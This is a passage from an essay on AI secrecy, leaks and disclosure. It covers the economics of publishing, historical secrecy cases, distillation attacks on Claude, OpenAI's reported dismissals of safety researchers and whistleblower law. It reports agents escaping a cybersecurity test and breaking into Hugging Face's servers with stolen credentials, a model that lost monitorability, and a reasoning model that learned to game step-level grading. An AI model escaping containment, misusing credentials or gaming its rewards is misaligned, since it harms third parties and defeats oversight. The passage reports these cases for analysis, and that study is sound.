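Suppose instead that the developer waits until it knows whether the method is harmful, publishes only if it is not, and loses a share $d$ of the benefit through the delay. The expected value of waiting is

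$$(1-p)(1-d)B$$

If the chance of harm is 5% and delay would lose 30% of the benefit, $B$, then waiting is worth $0.665B$. The developer should wait if the possible harm is more than about 6.7 times the benefit, and publish if it is less. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about secrecy because they have catastrophes of different sizes in mind. This calculation assumes that the developer learns something while it waits and that nobody else reveals the method in the meantime.

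MIRI's reasoning applies only partly to company methods. Its researchers worried that theories meant for safety might unexpectedly make AI more capable, whereas a company such as OpenAI develops methods like looping to increase capability. Soares also conceded that the worry matters less if very advanced AI is close, because a theoretical insight would have little time to influence it. He called the loss of collaboration with outside researchers "a real cost". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it useful that somebody had tried the policy, if only because others could observe the consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less.

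Few companies have explained how they decide what to keep secret. Kembery found only one published policy on information hazards, a 2022 blog post by the AI company Conjecture. Conjecture defined several levels of secrecy and appointed a coordinator, but didn't explain which kinds of technology belonged at which level. Without such rules, outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding a method because it is dangerous or because it is profitable.

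### Warnings about test results

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warned that even the results of safety tests can be hazardous. Its writers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, and included Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI. They wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and weapons design. But if a published test showed that a model had a new and harmful ability, governments or criminals might start investing in that ability. The paper repeated a saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

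They applied the same caution to elicitation techniques, which draw out abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use. A tester may need creative prompts or extra training to find the worst a model can do, and a malicious user could apply the same technique to a similar model. They also feared that a developer might cut its safety work to catch up if it learned from a rival's results that it was falling behind.

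Shevlane and colleagues suggested, as one possible policy, that developers promptly tell each other about important alignment problems but describe only in general terms how they trained the model. If a particular class of methods was causing the problem, the developer should share more. Under this policy, if OpenAI found that looping was a cause of Astra's lost monitorability, it should tell its competitors, even though that would confirm a trade secret.

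### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known security argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI companies were protecting secrets of enormous military value about as well as an ordinary start-up protects its software. He thought that methods, which he called algorithmic secrets, needed protection sooner than model weights, although most people worried about the weights. Stolen weights give a thief a model that will soon be obsolete, but a stolen method can be used in every later training run.

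Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were making training roughly three times as efficient each year. After several years, a country that kept its methods secret could have an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He thought that American restrictions on chip exports might triple what Chinese developers pay for computing power, so a year's worth of leaked methods could cancel the effect of the restrictions.

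He argued that this would make AI safer because a country with a lead of one or two years could stop for, say, six months to solve an alignment problem. If its secrets leaked and the lead shrank to a month or two, any pause would let a rival take the lead, so both sides would race ahead without precautions. He proposed data centres cut off from the internet, government vetting of researchers, strict limits on who knows what, and secure rooms like those used by intelligence agencies. These measures might slow American research by 10%, which he considered a small loss compared with letting competitors get everything.

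But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and the plan doesn't require a company or government to do that. Bostrom also described how racing ahead in secret can fail. Leaks may become more frequent as the leader gets further ahead of its rivals, because there is more to steal and more reason to steal it. If a country can't stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead, inventing new generations faster won't lengthen its lead and will only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. The leader would then do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

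Aschenbrenner's measures would also do little to prevent most of the leaks that reach the public. He thought the secrets could be protected because only dozens of people at a company need to know how to implement a breakthrough, though he accepted that more need to know the basic idea. Vetting and closely monitoring those dozens could protect the implementation details. The Astra report revealed little more than the basic idea, which a far larger group of employees probably knew.

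### Szilard, Fermi and Flerov

Advocates of secrecy often cite the history of the atomic bomb. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, began asking colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission because he feared that Nazi Germany would use them to build a bomb. Most refused. Edward Teller, who supported Szilard, later described a meeting at which Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics and that nobody would manage to produce nuclear energy anyway. In April, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurement of how many neutrons each fission releases, a number that helps determine whether a chain reaction is possible. That month, physicists in Germany wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

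The campaign did better in 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review papers on fission, and American journals began to hold some of them back. That autumn Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could serve in a reactor. Szilard asked him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, by Szilard's account, but eventually agreed. A few months later Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong, and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner argues that publishing Fermi's figure would have exposed the mistake, and that the mistake "ultimately doomed" the German effort.

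Historians have questioned whether it was so decisive. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities could have spoiled the measurement, and army officials still preferred heavy water, partly because very pure graphite would have been expensive. The German project also had far less money and staff than the American one. Still, the silence did the Allies little harm and denied their enemy a useful number. Specific data like this is also easier to protect than the general idea of a bomb, which every nuclear physicist knew by 1940.

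When researchers stop publishing, their silence can reveal that they are working in secret. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov looked through foreign journals in a university library to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on fission altogether. Without any help from spies, he correctly concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet programme. His letter was at most one of several reasons why the government restarted the research, because Soviet spies had obtained British reports on the bomb the previous autumn.

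Bostrom warns of this effect in general terms: an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. AI companies are less exposed to it than the physicists were, because they now withhold almost everything. OpenAI's silence about looping before September 2026 revealed nothing, since the company was equally silent about the rest of Astra's architecture. A company that published freely and then went quiet on one topic would draw attention to that topic. The history therefore suggests that blanket secrecy is more effective than selective secrecy, but it also has a greater downside, because the company has to withhold harmless and useful information as well.

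### The bird flu papers

Biologists disagreed over a similar question in 2011 and 2012. The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered a flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Fouchier described his group's result at a conference in September 2011, before publishing it.

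In December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. In January the researchers announced a pause in such experiments, which eventually lasted about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing the full papers after a delay, partly because health officials could use the mutations to recognise dangerous strains in the wild. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

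The board had wanted the journals to withhold the details from the public but give them to scientists and health officials who needed them. Nobody had a practical system for doing this, and officials couldn't create one in a few months. Many people had also already seen the manuscripts or heard the talks. The news that somebody had made such a virus had spread before any reviewer could consider whether to keep it secret, so the dispute was only about the remaining details. Most AI leaks would put regulators in the same position, because regulators would learn of a method only after the idea was public.

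No known attack or outbreak has resulted from the papers. That record is weak evidence for openness, because very few people have both the skill and the wish to misuse such a paper, and a single disaster would outweigh many years without one. The case does suggest that a developer cannot simply choose silence as a default, since scientists wanted credit, health officials wanted the data, and the authorities had no ready option between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

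### Espionage and distillation

Secrecy may achieve little if rivals can get the information anyway. Aschenbrenner's own account supports this objection. He describes researchers who talk too freely at parties in San Francisco, and cites the indictment of a Google engineer accused of taking AI code to China. According to the indictment, the engineer copied the files into a note-taking program, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night, but no public evidence shows how many methods foreign governments have stolen.

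More public information is available about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is a normal way for companies to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it covertly on a large scale. It alleged that they held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee.

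The alleged scale grew during the year. Lawfare described a letter in which Anthropic told lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July, or about 1.6 million a day, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, or about 0.9 million a day. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of the month. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and has lobbied for tighter export controls. They can't be added together because some of the periods overlap.

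Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), backed the accusations in a joint advisory. They named six companies, and said that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' development and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. At least one of their claims can't be right as written, because they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, well after the first versions of V3 and R1. The agencies may have had later versions in mind. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound" and that the Chinese government threatened "countermeasures".

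Even if every accusation is true, it isn't clear how much the Chinese developers gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as "very jagged". A developer without its own training process for some skill can improve quickly by copying a leading model's answers, but much distillation consists of routine work such as cleaning up existing data. Defences may also limit the gains. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. But these safeguards wouldn't stop a developer from buying records of other people's conversations with the model, which Martindale considers much harder to prevent.

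Distillation also copies what a model does without revealing how its developer built it. A company that trained on millions of Astra's answers would still not know which layers OpenAI repeats or how often. The chain of thought is the closest it could get to the method, and the distillers apparently knew this. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers. A method can therefore stay secret while distillation spreads many of the abilities that made it worth hiding. According to Anthropic, the copies are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, a rival could gain a dangerous ability even though the developer never disclosed its method.

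Defenders of secrecy can reply that even imperfect secrecy slows the spread of information. Kembery compares dangerous information to a disease, in which a small change in the rate of transmission has large effects. If everyone who hears a secret tells five others, the fourth round reaches 625 people, but if everyone tells only one other person, it reaches one. Kembery was discussing tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, where a delay of even a few hours can give the developer time to fix the weakness. A developer can't make rivals unlearn an architecture, so a delay is only useful there if somebody uses the time to make the method safer or to prepare for its spread.

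The case for secrecy is strongest for groups that can't afford spies or thousands of fraudulent accounts. A public description of a method reaches small companies and criminals as easily as it reaches a foreign government, although few of those companies and criminals could afford to train a leading model with it. Public silence does much less against a well-funded rival, which may already have the information. It also reliably keeps the method from outside safety researchers, because they don't steal information from companies.

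## The case for leaks and open speculation as a check on companies

Supporters of leaks and open speculation believe an imperfect warning about a dangerous method, even one based on a single anonymous source or an outsider's guess, is better than none. They argue that if secrecy keeps a method from outside safety researchers more reliably than from well-funded rivals, it excludes some of the people most likely to object to the danger. A company decides alone whether to use a method, although a mistake could harm people who have nothing to do with the company. Those people can't object to a method they have never heard of. Official disclosure usually comes when the model is finished, and the company chooses what to include.

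In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the testing ground during cybersecurity tests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task. Hugging Face was harmed even though it had no say in which models OpenAI tested or how well OpenAI contained them.

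### Models that stay inside the company

Disclosure comes late partly because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. Delaney and Acharya point out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and the public would have to wait months for it. Companies use some of this time for safety tests, which Delaney and Acharya welcome. But internal models are also the first to acquire skills such as hacking or helping to design bioweapons, and staff increasingly use them to build the next generation. A faulty or sabotaged model could pass its flaws on to later models before anyone outside the company knew the first one existed.

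Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require companies to report on their most capable internal models and their security plans. They don't recommend leaks, and they treat the escape of internal information as a threat in itself. Their evidence supports the premise that outsiders see too little, but it doesn't establish that employees should therefore talk to reporters.

Many of OpenAI's senior safety staff left in 2026, which makes it harder for outsiders to rely on one possible defence of secrecy, that a company's own safety staff see what the public can't. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of AI safety teams among those who had gone by mid-August. It also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models were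 in the middle of a messy reorganisation. People leave jobs for many reasons, so the departures don't prove that anyone had ignored a warning.

### Safety research that companies don't publish

Companies also withhold some of their safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, collects testimony from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company had many people working on safety but that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. A former policy researcher found work much harder to publish when it described a problem without offering a solution.

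Others had a better experience. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, thought the company published most of its work on such catastrophic risks, but added that colleagues might feel more pressure. Two Anthropic researchers said they and their colleagues were largely free to publish, and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it up. But the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that managers at Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several staff members before they could publish.

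A company might have selfish reasons to keep a safety technique to itself. Customers pay for reliable models, so the technique may be a selling point, and a company that can already meet a future safety law will have an advantage when that law takes effect. If the technique is too expensive to use, publishing it may lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. There is evidence of such motives in the self-driving car industry. In an April 2025 study, employees told Sandhaus and colleagues that their companies guarded crash data, which one employee called "the new gold", as a competitive asset.

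The case against AI companies is weaker. The post's author is confident that the companies keep some safety research internal but is much less sure why, and suspects that most of it goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time to write papers. The testimony comes from a handful of people, several unnamed, and can't show what share of the research stays unpublished or how much of that would have been useful to others. Some of the research should stay private, because describing how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers.

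Secrecy hurts outside researchers whatever its motive. If a researcher guesses that nobody has tried an idea, she may spend a year repeating work that a company finished long ago. If she and every other outsider wrongly assume that companies are already working on it, nobody does the work. A leak about a method can help her choose. The Astra report, for example, gave outsiders a reason to study the oversight of looped models in particular. But the benefit was indirect, because the leak was about a technique for making models more capable, and safety research itself rarely makes the news.

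### Warnings that had an effect

Publicity has sometimes changed companies' behavior when nothing else did. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise never to disparage it, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that the company backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. In an open letter that June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising their concerns. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish.

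In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and went public with his fear that AI would escape human control. US lawmakers responded by calling for new rules (BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said that his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill that three senators were negotiating.

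Kokotajlo and Coxon both spoke under their own names, so readers could judge who was warning them and what they stood to lose. Kokotajlo's complaint about the contract also didn't help any rival build a model. These cases are good evidence for letting employees speak openly, but weaker evidence for anonymous leaks about designs. The Astra leak had a more modest success, which was to get Pachocki to give a depth figure.

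Whether an uncertain alarm is worth raising depends on what a false one would cost. Let $q$ be the probability that a leak reveals a real danger that outsiders can help to remove, and $G$ the harm they would prevent. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm, and $C$ the cost of telling rivals about the method, which arises either way. The leak does more good than harm if

$$qG - (1-q)F - C > 0$$

Suppose that only one such leak in ten reveals a real danger, and that each leak also informs rivals, which does half as much harm as a false alarm. For the leaks to do more good than harm, the one good leak must prevent more than 14 times the harm of a false alarm. Somebody who expects a catastrophe will think that condition easy to meet, but defenders of secrecy also rely on the size of a possible catastrophe. A belief in large risks favours silence if the main danger is that others will copy the method,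 and disclosure if the main danger is what the developer is already doing with it.

Open speculation from public evidence is easier to defend than a leak because nobody breaks a promise and readers can check the reasoning. Such speculation can also correct a leak. Raschka had no inside information about Astra, but his explanation of what looping does and doesn't hide was more careful than much of the reporting.

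### The dismissals of October 2026

A month after the Astra report, OpenAI's treatment of three employees became the main test of how freely its staff could talk to outsiders. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all members of its safety team. Before joining the company, the three had together started the 2025 position paper on monitorability that critics later cited in criticising Astra. Korbak had since looked into why Astra had lost monitorability. He was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face incident and was trying to get several companies to commit to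 keeping their models monitorable.

OpenAI confirmed the dismissals the same day. It said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but it gave no specifics and didn't connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it added that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported.

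Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own version the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied giving The Information its story about Astra and said they didn't know who had. They also said they had no motive, because the article had undermined their efforts to agree with other companies on limits to unmonitorable designs.

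Each of them described a different dispute. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still developing its policies while he worked on it.

By Wang's account, OpenAI's stated complaint against her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

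Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Later in October the Wall Street Journal published a longer investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the investigation. OpenAI had treated the Astra article as a possible leak and set out to find the source. In September its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model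 designs, partly through disappearing messages, to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who had publicly criticised Astra's design. The three deny breaking any rules, and Greenblatt has also denied the suspicion.

OpenAI hasn't published the messages or the policies that it says the three violated. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the chats contained design details or whether anyone had approved the contact. Disappearing messages could be a sign of concealment, but many people use them as an ordinary precaution. No public evidence links the three to The Information, whose source remains unknown.

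The two sides may also be describing the same conduct. OpenAI could see an unauthorised conversation with METR as a plain breach of its information rules, and so deny that the dismissal had anything to do with safety, while Korbak could see the same conversation as the safety work OpenAI had hired him to do. In that case, the dispute depends on whether the rules were as clear in August as OpenAI said they were in October.

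### The dismissals of 2024

OpenAI had dismissed two researchers over an alleged leak before, in April 2024. The Information, citing one unnamed person, identified them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a team meant to keep advanced AI safe, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety. It couldn't establish what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal.

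Aschenbrenner and Balesni both said in their defence that they had consulted outside experts in the normal course of their work, and in both cases the company kept its evidence private. The public learned more in 2026, mainly because the three wrote a detailed letter and OpenAI answered it. Aschenbrenner published his case for locking down the AI companies in the same year that OpenAI dismissed him, so an accusation of leaking doesn't reliably indicate what somebody thinks about secrecy.

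### What whistleblower law protects

US law gives employees some protection when they report a danger to the authorities, but little when they describe a secret design to anyone else. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, forbids the largest developers from punishing employees for reporting a danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its work poses a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold for such a risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

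Federal protection is patchier, since the main whistleblower statute covers only government employees. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that people who work for listed companies may have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only if they report securities fraud or a similar offence. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. They write that it is unclear whether current law would protect that person, because a dangerous test isn't necessarily illegal.

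Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would close this gap. According to LawAI, a research institute, the bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security even if the company had broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version. Congress had adopted none of these by late August. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers were far from agreement and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

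Even Grassley's bill would probably not have protected the person who told The Information about Astra. According to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill covers reports made inside the company or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress, so a report to a newspaper would not qualify. The content would also be a problem, because a limited use of recurrent depth is neither a violation nor an obvious danger to the public. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and an employee who reveals a trade secret to a reporter may be breaking a contract or the law. The bill even counts a weakness that would let outsiders steal a company's algorithmic secrets as something an employee should report.

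An employee who tells an outside researcher about a design is no safer than one who tells a reporter. Greenblatt has no official powers, and METR is a private organisation, so telling either of them doesn't count as telling the authorities. The employee therefore depends on the company's permission, which is why the dispute over what OpenAI had permitted matters so much.

The restriction has a sound reason: officials can examine a secret without revealing it to every rival, as a newspaper story would. But officials may not understand the warning or may not act on it. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), a proposal from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, would therefore extend Grassley's bill to public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. In most cases, employees would have to try the official route first. It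 would still be hard to show that a general worry about a design, like the one behind the Astra story, meets those conditions.

### What leaks cost the people they are meant to help

Readers usually can't tell why an unnamed source is talking. The source may want to protect the public or to win an argument inside the company, and even a reporter who knows who the source is can judge the motive only in part. Anonymous sources can also expose people who argue for openness. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) records that the Wall Street Journal's first article on the dismissals didn't name the three researchers, and that the Journal added their names later on the word of anonymous sources. The researchers say they hadn't told the media they had lost their jobs.

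Errors can also outlast corrections. Garbled accounts of OpenAI's limit on looping were still appearing days after Pachocki's reply. A company may have to reveal more of its method to correct such a mistake, so it has a reason to leave the mistake alone. Employees are in a worse position. By the time the three published their letter, the accusation against them had been in the news for a week. They were also answering a rumour about a leaked board memo, which they wrote that OpenAI had never raised with them.

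The most serious drawback is that a leak can lead a company to tell its own staff less. If managers restrict who knows about a design, fewer employees can notice problems with it or argue against it, and outsiders become more dependent on the next leak. Korbak and colleagues feared something like this at OpenAI. They wrote that conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They had an obvious interest in presenting their dismissal as a danger to others, and nobody has measured how OpenAI's staff changed their behaviour. The company had other reasons to tighten security, since an engineer had recently been arrested on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

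Still, if the Journal's account is right, the search for one anonymous source ended with OpenAI dismissing three people who had argued for readable models and more outside scrutiny. Their complaint that the article had damaged talks between companies is plausible too, because competitors are unlikely to discuss limits on their designs if they expect the press to report them. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but in November the company named METR among the outside assessors it would place on its premises.

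## Whether leaked fragments help rivals copy a method

A leak does more good than harm only if the warning is worth more than the help it gives competitors, and people on both sides of that argument have mostly guessed how large the help is. A simple search problem gives a rough idea. Suppose a company knows of eight equally likely ways to get some improvement, only one of which works, and needs four weeks to test each. It will find the right one after 4.5 tests on average, or 18 weeks. If a true hint narrows the eight to two, the average falls to 1.5 tests, or six weeks. If the hint is false, the company wastes eight weeks on two dead ends before it starts on the other six, and the average rises to 22 weeks. With $q$ for the probability that the hint is true, following it takes an average of

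$$6q + 22(1-q)$$

weeks, which is less than 18 whenever $q$ is above one quarter.

So even a rumour that is probably wrong can be worth following. One quarter is also the chance that two directions picked at random would include the right one. More generally, a hint that points to $k$ out of $n$ directions saves time if it is right more often than $k/n$.

Real companies would usually save less than this. A company with enough staff and chips can test all eight directions at once and have its answer in four weeks even without the hint, so the hint saves only the cost of six tests. For a company that tests one direction at a time, if building the finished model takes another 30 weeks, a true hint shortens the whole project from 48 weeks to 36, a reduction of a quarter rather than two-thirds.

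### Q* and the guesses about it

On 22 November 2023, The Information reported that OpenAI had made a breakthrough on a project named Q* (pronounced "Q star"), and that the resulting model could solve mathematics problems it hadn't seen before. Reuters reported that the model did mathematics at the level of grade-school pupils. Neither outlet described the method, so outsiders had only a code name and one ability to work from.

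Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* made a careful guess about the project from public evidence. In 2021, OpenAI published a technique in which one model writes 100 answers to a problem and a second model, the verifier, picks the best. In May 2023, it reported better results from a verifier that grades every step, though it had to hire people to label 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions. The same month, researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind published Tree of Thoughts, in which a model explores several branching lines of reasoning and abandons those that fail. OpenAI had also hired Noam Brown, who built the first program to play poker at a superhuman level. The letter Q resembled the name of Q-learning, an older technique for estimating how much reward a move will bring.

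The article concluded that OpenAI was probably trying to combine a language model with the kind of tree search that DeepMind's AlphaGo used to choose its moves in Go. Ideally, OpenAI would train the combination by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also thought that Q* was an attempt at planning. The title of an article in Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, mentioned tree-of-thoughts reasoning and step-by-step reward models. For a rival, this speculation was a hint that pointed in two directions.

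A better hint came in July 2024, when Reuters reported that OpenAI now called the project Strawberry and that it resembled STaR, a method from Stanford. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and researchers train it further on the attempts that reached the right answer. STaR requires neither a tree nor a grade for each step.

OpenAI released a preview of the model, named o1, on 12 September 2024, almost ten months after the first reports, and the full version in December. The launch post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, stated that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Two charts showed accuracy on a mathematics competition rising with more training and with more time to answer. OpenAI also published several complete chains of thought as examples, although it hid the model's chains of thought from users of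 the product. It didn't describe the algorithm, the training problems or how it calculated rewards, so the older guess persisted after the launch. Metz (2024), for example, reminded readers of the May 2023 paper on rewarding each correct step in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*.

Brown and two colleagues said a little more in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Akkaya confirmed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the o1 models to think. Brown said that Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to try out many possible continuations, had worked for Go but not for poker, and he contrasted it with o1's generality. This makes it unlikely that o1 uses an AlphaGo-style search, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI graded individual steps during training.

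### What DeepSeek-R1 revealed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's launch. The reasoning model was about as strong as the full version of o1. DeepSeek also published its weights and a paper on its method, which was simpler than most outsiders had guessed.

DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, an experimental version. It took an ordinary language model and gave it problems that a program could check, such as mathematics questions with a known answer and coding tasks with tests. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. A correct final answer earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning in the required format, but nobody graded the steps in between. If the $G$ answers in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the training algorithm gives answer $i$ the score

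$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

It then adjusts the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose four answers out of sixteen are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the model gets every answer right or every answer wrong, all the scores are zero and it learns nothing from that problem.

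During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought grew longer, though nobody had asked for this, and it began to go back and correct itself. For the final R1, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples to make the reasoning more readable and ran further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, compared with 79.2% for o1.

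DeepSeek also reported that it had tried and failed to make use of both techniques that people had associated with Q*, which were grading each step of reasoning and tree search. It found it hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step was right, since automatic graders were unreliable and human graders couldn't keep up. The model also learned to earn high grades without reasoning better. Tree search had too many options to explore, because a language model chooses each token from more than 100,000, whereas a chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. DeepSeek limited how far each branch could spread, but this left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. It also couldn't train a good enough model to evaluate unfinished answers. It cautioned that these failures didn't prove that the techniques can't work.

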